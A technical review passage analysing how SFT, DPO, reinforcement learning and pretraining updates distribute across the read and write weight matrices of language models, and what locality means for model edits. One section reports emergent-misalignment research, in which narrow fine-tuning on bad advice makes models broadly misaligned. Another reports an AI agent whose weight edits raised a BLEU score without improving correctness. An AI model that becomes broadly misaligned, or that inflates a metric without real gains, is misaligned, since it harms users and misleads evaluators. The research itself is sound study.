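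The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion better than it supports a comparison of objectives. The continued-text branch trained on the same kind of text that defined the input subspace, which may explain why its read RSF is nearly twice as high as the others. The DPO branch hardly learned the preferences, widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers on only 46 to 55 percent of held-out pairs, about what chance would give. The branches were very short, with a batch size of 2. They also all started from one small model, so the small differences between seeds do not indicate how much the result would vary between models. The write value of 1.42 is higher than any of the 14 values in the larger models, so Pythia-410M does not exactly reproduce their results.

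Altaf found a similar result for preference training that did work, by comparing DPO on real and half-swapped preference labels. On held-out pairs, the model trained on real labels favoured the preferred answer 65 percent of the time, while the one trained on half-swapped labels was at chance. Yet the 16 strongest output directions of the two updates overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as the 0.28 between two ordinary DPO runs with different seeds and data samples. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. What the model learned about preferences thus had little effect on which directions the update used most. It had more effect on the signs, as the cosine between the full updates was 0.084 for the two ordinary runs and 0.040 for the ordinary run and the half-swapped run.

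### The leading directions of the weights themselves

For OLMo 2, whether the updates look close to random depends heavily on the reference subspace, so the description is meaningful only when that subspace is named. The write updates from SFT had an RSF of 4.22 in the leading singular directions of the matrices' own weights, but were at or slightly below chance relative to the model's activations. The read updates had an RSF of 8.63 in the leading directions of their own weights and 2.01 relative to the activations. Both groups of updates thus follow the structure of the existing weights, but only the read updates also favour the main input directions.

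Reinforcement learning may differ from SFT in this respect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, studied models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. They kept only the components of each base matrix with the largest singular values and marked the largest entries of the result, which they call principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and weights close to zero more often. Two models trained on preferences, one of them with DPO, also had changes concentrated away from the principal weights.

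Unlike RSF, this measure counts which entries changed at 16-bit precision, regardless of how much or in which direction. At that precision, a stored weight changes only if the update is at least about 0.2 to 0.4 percent of the weight's size. Large weights therefore need larger updates to change, and principal weights tend to be large, so rounding could explain some of the apparent avoidance of principal weights. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the sparsity of these updates, which left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged. They also found that most of the sparsity disappeared at a higher learning rate. They argue that rounding cannot be the whole cause, because training keeps its running totals at higher precision and because five runs with different data and algorithms changed similar sets of weights.

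They also tested whether the base weights determine where the changes occur. In one layer of a Qwen3 model, they rotated the value and attention output matrices without changing the model's outputs. They then trained the modified model and compared the changed entries with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the rotated layer but remained high in untouched layers. The location of the changes therefore depends on the matrix's entries and not only on the function it computes. However, the rotation also changes the size of each entry, and so which updates survive rounding, which means the test does not separate the two explanations.

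SFT needs a different kind of evidence, because it changed 81 to more than 99 percent of all entries, and a list of changed entries therefore shows little about what it favours. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that SFT concentrates on principal weights, and they report that SFT rotated the leading singular directions of the matrices much more than reinforcement learning did. Unlike RSF, this comparison does not remove the effect of update size. SFT updates are usually much larger, and a larger update generally rotates the singular directions more, whatever its own direction. The better evidence for SFT is the pair of OLMo 2 values above, 8.63 and 4.22. *Geometric Calibration of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also describes SFT updates as typically dense and aligned with principal directions, but the studies it cites for this include the one by Zhu and colleagues.

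Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, found no clean division between the two kinds of training. They examined 12 sequences of training stages in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and rewrote each update in the singular directions of the base matrix:

P = Uᵀ ΔW V

Here ΔW is the update, and the columns of U and V are the base matrix's output and input directions. A diagonal entry of P strengthens or weakens the existing link between an input direction and its matching output direction. An off-diagonal entry links an input direction to a different output direction, so that input direction 1, for example, also produces some of output direction 2. If the matrix is not square, part of the update can also lie outside the base matrix's directions.

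Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning changed the relative sizes of the singular values much. The cosine between the lists of singular values before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case. This only partly conflicts with the view that SFT distorts the spectrum, because the cosine stays the same when all singular values scale equally and depends mostly on the largest ones.

Qi and colleagues then deleted the diagonal part of each update and retested the models on mathematics. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had improved the base model, scores stayed within 4.3 points of their previous values. The exception, a small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often fell into loops of self-correction. In most of the other cases, the diagonal part held at most 1.1 percent of the update's squared size, and deleting a random part of the same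 size also did little harm. These cases therefore provide little evidence about whether the diagonal directions are special, though they do show that the gains do not depend on strengthening or weakening existing links.

The order of training seems to matter as much as the method. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the two updates were nearly perpendicular, and in 6 of 12 cases they opposed each other slightly more than chance would predict. Qi and colleagues found much closer alignment between SFT and reinforcement-learning updates made independently from the same base model. In one pair with controlled data and compute, the updates were nearly identical in direction and size. Part of the contrast that Zhu and colleagues report may therefore come from comparing a large first stage with a small second one. However, Qi and colleagues' test does not rule out that reinforcement learning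 avoids the leading directions, because the diagonal of P includes weak singular directions as well as strong ones.

### Directions that separate fine-tunes share

The strongest enrichment in a write subspace comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and three published misaligned versions of it, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. Nadaf used the misaligned versions' updates to the write matrices in the middle layers to build an 8-dimensional subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

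Nadaf then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on narrow data that induces misalignment, using LoRA on the write matrices. LoRA trains an update of the form BA, where the columns of B are the directions that the update can write to the residual stream. On average, 17.1 percent of B's squared size was in the shared subspace, about a hundred times the 0.16 percent expected by chance. This share only approximates the RSF of the full update, which also depends on how strongly A weights each column of B.

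A hundredfold enrichment in Nadaf's subspace is consistent with an RSF of 1.10 in the prediction subspace, because Nadaf's subspace comes from the updates of similar fine-tunes and the prediction subspace comes from the unembedding. The hundredfold enrichment shows that the write updates from several fine-tunes of one model point in similar directions, and that write updates can be far from random even when they barely favour the prediction subspace. It does not show how those directions affect the logits.

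It also does not show that the directions are specific to misalignment. Nadaf did not build a matching subspace from harmless fine-tunes, and Altaf's results suggest that harmless fine-tunes would share some of the same structure. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions, Wikipedia text or Python code. The 16 strongest output directions of updates from two different kinds of data overlapped by 0.20 to 0.22. Two runs on the same kind of data with different seeds overlapped by 0.26 to 0.32, so most of the shared structure in this model did not depend on the data. The data mattered more in SmolLM2-360M, where the overlap was 0.12 to 0.13 across kinds of data and 0.34 to 0.51 within one kind. The overlaps in both models were far above chance.

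### Where updates could land

A training method may put most of its update in certain directions even if it could work without them. Ruscio and Thompson tested this for groups of matrices by training LoRA adapters on one group at a time. They chose each adapter's rank so that every version had the same number of trainable parameters, then measured how much the loss fell on held-out SFT data.

| Trainable matrices | Fall in loss (nats) | Change in WikiText perplexity | RSF in the prediction subspace |
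|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.205 | +0.4 to +0.5% | 1.04–1.07 |
| Value and MLP input | 0.250 | −0.5 to −0.6% | 1.04–1.07 |
| Write | 0.244 | −0.3% | 1.14–1.15 |
| All | 0.248 | −0.5% | 0.98–1.17 |

Adapters on the write matrices alone, or on the value and MLP input matrices alone, did about as well as adapters on everything. Adapters on the read matrices alone achieved 83 percent of the full improvement, the least of any group. The strong enrichment of read updates in the 14 aligned models therefore does not mean that alignment has to happen in the read matrices. Even when only the write matrices were adapted, their updates did not turn much towards the prediction subspace. The experiment used only two seeds and one training recipe, and it measured loss rather than behaviour, so it does not establish that the resulting models would act alike.

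Nadaf ran a similar test on directions within the write matrices. At every step of a second training run, Nadaf removed the part of the gradient that pointed into the shared 8-dimensional subspace. The share of B in that subspace fell from 17.1 to 0.08 percent, about half the chance level, but judged misalignment fell only from 22.6 to 20.9 percent, because the model became misaligned through other directions. The shared directions still had some specific influence. Blocking them lowered the model's relative preference for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats on average, compared with 0.15 nats for 8 random directions. Unlike blocking random directions, it also greatly reduced the model's ability to write in the voice of a bad character on request.

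Qi and colleagues found similar redundancy in reinforcement learning. Keeping only the off-diagonal part of an update, or only the part outside the base matrix's directions, often preserved most of the gain. After supervised fine-tuning, the two parts were less interchangeable, and the more important part differed between models.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning while allowing only some of its weights to change. Training only the most principal 50 percent of the weights slowed learning the most and clearly reduced accuracy. Training only the weights that were non-principal or close to zero, about 70 percent of the total, closely tracked unrestricted training and reached comparable accuracy. They also tried PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the leading singular directions of the weights. It gave no clear gain over ordinary LoRA and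 often collapsed at higher learning rates.

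## Why updates to read and write matrices differ

Read updates have about twice the random share in the input subspace, while write updates barely favour the prediction subspace. Ruscio and Thompson trace this difference to how gradients form. Their argument has five premises:

1. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, and each token contributes the product of two vectors: the activation entering the matrix and the upstream gradient at its output.
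2. The residual stream supplies the activation for a read matrix and the upstream gradient for a write matrix.
3. Activations are concentrated in a few directions, whatever the training objective.
4. Upstream gradients point into the prediction subspace only early in pretraining.
5. The optimiser and the cancellation between tokens weaken or shrink the gradient without erasing its orientation.

The first two premises follow from calculus. The other three are empirical and could have turned out false.

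### The gradient as a sum of outer products

A matrix W turns an activation a into an output z = Wa. A small change dz in the output changes the loss by δ · dz, where δ is the upstream gradient. If the weight in row i and column j rises by a small amount ε, output i rises by εaⱼ and the loss changes by εδᵢaⱼ. The derivative for that weight is therefore δᵢaⱼ, and the derivatives for all the weights form the rank-one matrix δaᵀ, called an outer product. Over many tokens, the gradient is

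G = Σₜ δₜaₜᵀ

Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 1) and (3, −1) and upstream gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first token contributes a matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0), and the second contributes one with rows (0, 0) and (3, −1). Their sum has rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). Its squared size is 20, of which 18, or 90 percent, is in the first column, the same share as the activations' squared length along the first axis. Each row holds half of the squared size, just as the upstream gradients divide equally between the two output axes.

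A read matrix W takes its input from the residual stream, so the stream directions in G come from the activations and are 90 percent along one axis. When W instead writes its output to the stream, these directions come from the upstream gradients and are evenly spread. The same gradient can therefore look strongly oriented or random, depending on which side of the matrix connects to the stream.

With several tokens, G does not have to follow the activations. If the second token's upstream gradient were (−1, 0), the sum would have rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). The large entries would cancel, and the first axis's share would drop from 90 percent to zero. In general, the squared size of G inside an input subspace with projection Π is

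‖GΠ‖² = Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² ‖Πaₜ‖² + Σₛ≠ₜ (δₛ · δₜ)(aₛ · Πaₜ)

The single-token terms follow the activations. The token-pair terms can add to or cancel the single-token terms, and they are zero when the upstream gradients are perpendicular. Calculus alone does not determine how large the token-pair terms are.

### Where a gradient can lie and where it does lie

Ruscio and Thompson distinguish containment, or which directions a gradient can include, from concentration, or how its squared size is divided among them. Every row of a read gradient is a combination of activations, so it lies in the space the activations span. In the last layer, every column of a write gradient is a combination of the unembedding's rows, if one ignores the final normalisation. In earlier layers this holds only approximately, because the upstream gradient also passes back through the later layers.

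Containment rules out very little. An unembedding has tens of thousands of rows, which normally span the whole stream, so almost any update can be written as a combination of them. The activations of a few thousand varied tokens also span nearly the whole stream. Containment matters only for small batches. For example, the gradient from 512 tokens can occupy at most 512 dimensions of a stream 2,048 wide. An RSF above 1 after a long training run therefore needs an explanation based on concentration.

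### Read matrices follow the activations

Activation variance is highly concentrated in a few directions. In five base models, Ruscio and Thompson found that the top 50 directions held 43 to 61 percent of the variance at a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, compared with 1.2 to 2.4 percent expected by chance. The activations also come from the forward pass, which the model completes before computing any loss, so switching the objective at a given checkpoint changes the upstream gradients but not the activations for the same text. This fits the finding that read updates were enriched under all three objectives in the Pythia-410M branches.

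Gradients in other models show the same link. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models, including Pythia-410M. It computed the main activation directions from early checkpoints, then took the ratio of the gradient's squared size along those directions to its squared size in an equally large perpendicular subspace. At the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the ratio was 58.7 in the first 30 percent of training and 21.8 in the last 30 percent. It fell from 21.3 to 2.3 in EuroBERT-610m, which learns to fill in masked words rather than predict the next one.

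These ratios cannot be compared with RSF, because the perpendicular subspace contains much less activation energy than a random subspace would. Bernas and colleagues also kept the early directions fixed, so part of the decline may come from the activations moving away from them. In a few models, such as the French model ModernCamemBERT, the ratio rose.

Ruscio and Thompson measured the concentration in both the raw gradient and the actual training step. In two sets of measurements, the RSF of the read gradients in the input subspace fell from 10.0 to 5.9 and from 7.6 to 3.1 after the Adam optimiser processed them.

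Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If a gradient has entries of about 10 in one column and 1 in another, the first column holds 99 percent of the squared size before the division and half afterwards. But Adam rescales individual weights rather than directions, so if the dominant input direction is (1, 1), the entries in both columns are equally large and the division leaves the direction unchanged. This may be why Adam reduces the concentration but does not remove it.

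By contrast, cancellation between tokens removed more than 90 percent of their contributions but left the orientation of the sum about the same. This can happen if cancellation is equally strong inside and outside the input subspace. For example, if the contributions inside shrink from 60 to 6 and those outside from 40 to 4, the gradient is ten times smaller but has the same proportions. Cancellation then makes the weight update smaller without changing its orientation.

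These measurements used batches of about 512 tokens, far fewer than a typical pretraining step uses. Even unrelated contributions largely cancel in a batch of this size. The sum of 512 unrelated vectors of equal length is about 23 times as long as one of them, or 4 percent of their combined length. The gradient of a small batch may therefore be mostly noise, and the part that persists over thousands of steps could point in a different direction.

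The gradient from a single batch can be a poor guide to how weights move over a long run. In *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, Xu (2026) trained a 51-million-parameter transformer with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and identified the main direction in which each layer's weights drifted from their starting values. Single-batch gradients had a cosine of about 0.01 with that direction, while the change over 200 early steps had a cosine of 0.20 to 0.34. The cosine is higher over many steps because a weak push that keeps the same sign accumulates while larger fluctuations cancel.

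Xu also replaced AdamW with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which does not rescale the update to each weight separately. From step 600 to step 2,000, one direction captured almost all of the drift, compared with 62 percent under AdamW. The optimiser affects the path the weights take, but the comparison is rough because the model trained much worse without AdamW, reaching a loss of 5.1 instead of 1.6. These directions also belong to the space of all the weights in a layer, so the experiment does not test whether Adam weakens enrichment in the input subspace.

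The direct gradient measurements changed one of Ruscio and Thompson's conclusions. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, the share of aligned models' read updates that lay in the input subspace was only 3 to 8 percent of the activations' share. They inferred that alignment gradients point away from the dominant activations. In the October version, they found that raw gradients follow the activations and that the optimiser removes part of this concentration. The exact size of the final enrichment is still unexplained. Adam's steps had an RSF of 3.1 to 5.9, while the released aligned models averaged about 2, but these figures come from different models and training runs.

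Query updates were much more enriched than key updates in the last tenth of Pythia-410M's pretraining. The query and key matrices of a layer receive the same activations, so the difference must come from the upstream gradients or the optimiser. One possible cause is the softmax in attention. Adding the same vector to every key changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. If one ignores position encodings, the upstream gradients of the keys in a text must therefore sum to zero, so anything that all the activations share cancels out of the key update, as in the two-token example with (1, 0) and (−1, 0). In the SFT version of Mistral-7B, however, the query and key updates had almost the same RSF, 1.75 and 1.80.

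### Write matrices follow the upstream gradient

For a write matrix, the upstream gradient determines the stream directions, and it starts at the loss. Pretraining and SFT both use cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of the actual next token y. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, the loss is

L = −z_y + log Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

The derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is pᵢ − 1 if token i is the actual next token and pᵢ otherwise, where pᵢ is the model's probability for token i. In the earlier example, the model gave Paris, Lyon and Rome probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the text continued with Lyon, the derivatives would be 0.84, −0.89 and 0.04. Training would therefore raise the logit for Lyon and lower the other two, mainly the one for Paris.

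Since the stream reaches logit i through the unembedding row wᵢ, the gradient at the stream, ignoring the final normalisation, is

δ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ − w_y

The vector δ is the average row, weighted by the model's predictions, minus the row of the correct token. Any component that the plausible tokens' rows share cancels out. Suppose the row for Paris is (10, 1), the row for Lyon is (10, −1), the model gives each a probability of one half, and Paris is correct. The first axis accounts for 99 percent of each row's squared length, but δ is (0, −1) and has no component along that axis.

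This subtraction may explain much of the weak enrichment on the write side. In the first version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson estimated how much of the correct next tokens' rows lies in the prediction subspace. The share was 13 to 29 percent in the five base models, compared with about 1 to 2 percent by chance. If the gradient consisted only of the correct token's row, write updates would be strongly enriched, but their actual shares were 3 to 11 times smaller than the estimate. Ruscio and Thompson attributed the shortfall to interference between training steps, but the estimate also leaves out the predicted tokens' rows, which the formula subtracts from the correct one.

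The October version measures the upstream gradients directly. Later in training they are still concentrated, with a few directions holding much of their squared length, but these directions are mostly not those of the prediction subspace. In OLMo-2-1B, their overlap with the prediction subspace was 0.026 to 0.035, compared with 0.024 by chance. Write updates therefore look nearly random relative to the unembedding, even though the gradients behind them are concentrated. This concentration may also explain why the write updates of Nadaf's separate fine-tunes overlapped so much.

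### How pretraining gives the write matrices their orientation

The gradient formula also suggests why the earliest steps might differ. Averaged over the training text, the derivative for a token's logit is the model's average probability for that token minus the token's actual frequency. An untrained model gives every token a similar probability, so this average is large and negative for common words. Training therefore keeps pushing the stream in the same direction to make common words more likely. Once the average predictions match the frequencies, this push disappears, and the remaining gradient depends on context. This explanation is inferred from the formula, but it fits the course of training that Ruscio and Thompson observed.

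They used saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M to track how much the write matrices favour the prediction subspace during training. The RSF values below compare the complete weight matrices, rather than their updates, with the prediction subspace at the same step. The last column shows how similar that subspace is to the one at the start of training, with 1 meaning identical.

| Step | RSF of write matrices | Similarity to initial prediction subspace |
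|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.05 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 2.08 | 0.14 |
| 16,000 | 1.59 | 0.14 |
| 64,000 | 1.38 | 0.14 |
| 143,000 | 1.30 | 0.14 |

At step 16, the write matrices are essentially random. By step 1,000, less than one percent of the way through training, they strongly favour the prediction subspace. Over the same steps, the unembedding changes so much that its leading directions have little relation to the initial ones. The write matrices and the directions that move the logits most therefore develop over the same period. There are no measurements between steps 256 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 4,000, so the write matrices could favour the subspace most strongly in either gap.

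In the first version of their paper, Ruscio and Thompson also infer that the prediction subspace had settled by step 1,000, because its similarity to the initial subspace stopped falling. This is weak evidence, since a subspace that already has little in common with its starting position can keep turning for a long time without the similarity changing much. Comparing consecutive checkpoints would be a better test.

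The RSF can fall from 2.52 to 1.30 even if later updates do not avoid the prediction subspace, because adding randomly oriented changes to an enriched matrix dilutes the enrichment. If the pattern from step 1,000 survived intact and everything added later had an RSF of 1, a final value of 1.30 would mean that the early pattern made up about a fifth of the matrix's squared size. The upstream gradients of Pythia-410M still favoured the prediction subspace somewhat at the final checkpoint, with an overlap of 0.105 against 0.049 by chance. In this model the preference weakens during training but does not disappear, which is consistent with the mild write enrichment in the branches that started from that checkpoint.

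Activations in larger models show a similar effect of pretraining. At the middle layer of four trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, about 15 to 16 percent of the stream's squared length was in the prediction subspace. In a randomly initialised Llama-3.2-3B, the share was 1.6 percent, exactly the chance level.

### Sharp targets or the stage of training?

Ruscio and Thompson's two versions give different reasons for the weak enrichment of later write updates. The May version attributes it to the sharpness of the training signal. Cross-entropy has a one-hot target, which assigns probability 1 to one token and 0 to all others, so each example pushes strongly towards one answer. In this account, pretraining orients the write matrices because its targets are sharp, and alignment adds little because its signal is more diffuse. The October version attributes the weak enrichment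 to the stage of training and holds that, whatever the objective, upstream gradients point into the prediction subspace early on and mostly elsewhere later.

SFT is a problem for the sharpness account because it uses the same one-hot cross-entropy loss as pretraining. If sharp targets were enough, SFT would orient write updates towards the prediction subspace, but in the released models it barely does. Pretraining is a problem too, because Pythia-410M had one-hot targets throughout, yet the RSF of its write matrices rose and then fell. Results from the controlled branches are consistent with this, since continuing with plain text gave the same write RSF as SFT and DPO.

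DPO's agreement with the other two objectives is weaker evidence than it seems. At each token, the gradient of the DPO loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that is positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one. DPO therefore has a one-hot target at every token, as SFT does, so comparing the two hardly varies the sharpness of the targets.

Results from other kinds of model also suggest that one-hot targets are not enough to concentrate activations in the prediction subspace. Ruscio and Thompson measured activations in Mamba-370M, which replaces attention with a recurrent update, and Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Both train with cross-entropy, but at most 3 percent of their activations' squared length was in the prediction subspace. The May version attributes this to differences in how gradients travel through the networks.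 It also reports that the share in Dream-7B fell from 2.9 to 1.0 percent as the proportion of masked tokens rose, and attributes the drop to having fewer gradients. But Ruscio and Thompson varied the masking only while running the trained model, when there are no gradients, so the result does not show how training shaped the weights.

The evidence favours the October version, although "stage of training" describes when the change happens more than why. Many things change together in early training, including the learning rate, the size of the weights and the accuracy of the predictions. A sharper test would be to train some models from scratch with one-hot targets and others with softened targets, then compare the first few thousand steps. The early peak in the write matrices also comes from one small model, whose stream is a quarter to half as wide as those of most of the aligned models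 the peak is meant to explain. The peak could differ in height or timing in a model with billions of parameters.

### The contrastive exception

Contrastive training is a better test of the objective because it has no target tokens. It trains a model to represent whole texts as vectors, so that a query's vector is close to that of a matching passage and far from those of other passages. The loss does not use the unembedding. Ruscio and Thompson measured four models trained this way, shown here with an SFT version of Mistral-7B for comparison.

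| Model | Write, prediction subspace | Read, input subspace |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 1.07 | 1.36 |
| MPNet-base | 1.07 | 1.92 |
| GTE-Qwen2-1.5B | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 1.71 | 1.28 |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 1.13 | 1.77 |

Read updates are enriched in every row, as the argument about activations predicts. Three of the contrastive models also have nearly random write updates, but E5-Mistral-7B's write RSF of 1.71 is higher than that of any of the 14 aligned models.

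The May version counts this as support for the sharpness account because E5-Mistral-7B trained with hard negatives. These are wrong passages that resemble the right answer, and they give a clearer signal than unrelated passages from the same batch. But the SFT model, which started from the same base and trained on one-hot targets, had an RSF of only 1.13. If sharp token targets explained the difference, its RSF should have been higher than E5-Mistral-7B's. The result also contradicts the stage account, which predicts that E5-Mistral-7B's write updates would be close to random because it started from a fully pretrained model.

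One possible explanation is that contrastive gradients could point into the prediction subspace without involving the unembedding. Ignoring the scaling of vectors to unit length, the gradient for a query is proportional to the average of the passage vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns to them, minus the vector of the correct passage. This is the cross-entropy formula with passage vectors in place of unembedding rows. The passage vectors are final activations, which pretraining has already tilted towards the prediction subspace. However, GTE-Qwen2-1.5B also started from a pretrained next-token predictor and trained with the same type of loss, and its write RSF is only 1.10. The hard negatives, the training data or the base model could account for the difference, and telling which would require a comparison that changes one of these at a time.

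## What it means for an edit to be local

The input and output sides of a weight matrix matter for deliberate edits as well as for training. Developers want an edit to be local, which can mean three things. The edit can change few weights. It can affect few inputs, so that most prompts get the same response as before. Or it can affect few outputs, so that only a small part of a changed response is different, such as the probability of one word. An edit can be local in one of these senses and not in the others, as we can see with a very small matrix.

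### Editing one side of a matrix or both

The matrix W with rows (2, 4) and (1, 3) maps the input (1, 0) to (2, 1) and the input (0, 1) to (4, 3).

An edit on the output side multiplies W from the left. Halving the first output gives a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (1, 3), so the two inputs now produce (1, 1) and (2, 3). The second output stays the same for every input, while the first changes for every input except those, such as (2, −1), for which it was already zero.

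An edit on the input side multiplies W from the right. Halving the first input gives a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0.5, 3). The input (0, 1) still produces (4, 3), but (1, 0) now produces (1, 0.5), half its previous output. The edit changes the response to any input with a nonzero first component, and it usually changes every component of the output.

For a direction u or v of length 1 and a strength α, the two edits are

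- output side: W − αu(uᵀW)
- input side: W − α(Wv)vᵀ

Both changes have rank one. In the output-side change, the editor picks the output direction u, and the existing matrix determines which inputs trigger the change. The input-side change lets the editor pick the trigger v instead, while the matrix determines how the output changes. With a general rank-one edit uvᵀ, the editor can choose both u and v. For example, subtracting 1 from the top-left entry of W changes the output for (1, 0) from (2, 1) to (1, 1) without changing the output for (0, 1).

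That edit also changes only one weight, but an edit to more weights can preserve outputs that an edit to fewer weights would change. Adding uvᵀ with u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1) changes all four weights of W, yet the input (1, 1) still produces (6, 4). The single-weight edit changes that output to (5, 4). To alter one fact about one subject, ROME generally changes almost every entry of an MLP output matrix, which has about 67 million weights in GPT-J.

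Conversely, changing very few weights can alter the notation a model uses across a whole class of problems. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent edit a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. By changing at most 0.0084 percent of the weights, the agent raised the model's score on second-order differential equations by 24 to 32 percent. The score was BLEU, which measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference. When the researchers substituted the solutions back into the equations, they found no improvement in correctness. The model was writing its formulas in a style closer to that of the references.

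How many inputs an edit affects depends on the model's activations. A rank-one edit affects every input that is not perpendicular to v, and perpendicular inputs are rare in practice. Activations are concentrated in a few directions, so an edit whose v lies along one of them will affect nearly every prompt to some degree.

### How a change in one layer spreads

An edit to one layer can also affect later layers, because they all read the altered residual stream. Ruscio and Thompson compared how read and write edits spread in 20 base and aligned models. In each model, they chose a layer about two-thirds of the way through and used the averaged unembedding direction of a set of target words. They then applied the formulas above with α = 0.5, either on the input side of the query and key matrices or on the output side of the two write matrices, and measured how much the attention scores changed.

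At the edited layer, the read edit changed the scores directly, while the write edit had no effect on them because attention comes before the write matrices. In later layers, the disturbance from the read edit was 0.93 to 0.97 times that from the write edit in every model. Ruscio and Thompson conclude that neither kind of matrix is special in how far a change spreads.

However, the two edits had equal strength only in that they shared a direction and a value of α. Ruscio and Thompson acknowledge that they did not match the sizes of the edits. In the small example, halving the first output changes the weights twice as much as halving the first input (2.24 against 1.12). If the write edits in the real models were also twice as large, a ratio near 1 would mean that read edits disturb later attention about twice as much for their size. The test shows that both kinds of edit reach later layers,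 but it measures the size of the disturbance, not its effect on predictions.

The choice of layer can also affect damage that the usual tests do not detect. In *Edit at your own risk*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) edited image models, for example to recognise vehicles on snow as well as on roads, and then tested them on altered images, such as blurred ones. All the editing methods tended to reduce accuracy on these images, including methods that changed a single layer. Edits to different layers sometimes did about equally well on the editing task but reduced accuracy on the altered images by different amounts.

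### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layers with causal tracing, their noise-and-restore procedure for locating where a model stores a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts where editing works. For 652 facts that GPT-J gets right, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with ROME's success in editing the same fact there.

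At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent. Tracing also placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and related methods edit, although edits within that range work well.

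Part of this result could be a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average. That left more variance for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

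As an explanation, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that several layers could store the same fact. Tracing may still correctly identify where the information is during normal processing, but that is a different question from where an edit would work best.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the opposite inference, from a successful edit to a location. They started from an existing method that makes the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. The method picks the heads whose outputs best let a simple classifier tell true answers from false ones. With the method's own vectors, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones, which seems like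 good evidence that they encode truthfulness.

The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained rank-one changes to the attention output matrices on pairs of true and false answers, and restricted the changes to the chosen heads. Edits at 16 random heads were often as effective as edits at the selected ones, and about as effective as training with no restriction on heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched the unrestricted training, and none of the five had done well in the classifier test.

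Wang and Veitch's single-head edits were only partly confined to one head. Their formula restricts what the edit writes, but the edit's strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so it could use information from the other 31. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. The study covers one behaviour in one model, but one clear counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit is weak evidence of location. Showing that the model normally depends on a component requires further evidence, for example that the behaviour fails without it.

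### Measuring side effects

After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the standard specificity test checks only that the model still gives Paris a higher probability than Rome as the location of the Louvre, so it can miss a lot of damage. If the probability of Paris fell from 0.60 to 0.10 and that of Rome rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the edit would pass. Hase and colleagues use a graded version that measures how far the probability of the new answer, Rome, moves, and this edit would score 0.96 out of 1. Neither measure reflects the large drop in the probability of Paris.

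Liu and colleagues showed how much the standard test can overlook. They changed 2,000 facts in Llama 3 at once with MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts, and varied its penalty for disturbing other knowledge. They then compared the edited and unedited models on the prompts about neighbouring subjects.

| Penalty | Old answer beats new one | Same top token as unedited model | KL divergence from unedited model |
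|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 15,000 (usual value) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

At the usual penalty, the standard score is less than two points below the unedited model's, but the most probable next token has changed on almost a quarter of the prompts. Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editing methods on two datasets. Rankings by KL divergence and by the top token were similar on both datasets, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.97, where 1 means the same order. Rankings by the two standard scores had correlations of only 0.28 and −0.09, so the method that looks most local by those scores depends heavily on the dataset.

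These comparisons favour the newer measures somewhat, because the penalty and the KL divergence both track distance from the original model. The newer measures also cover only the first token after the prompt. Still, they detect changes that comparing two answers misses.

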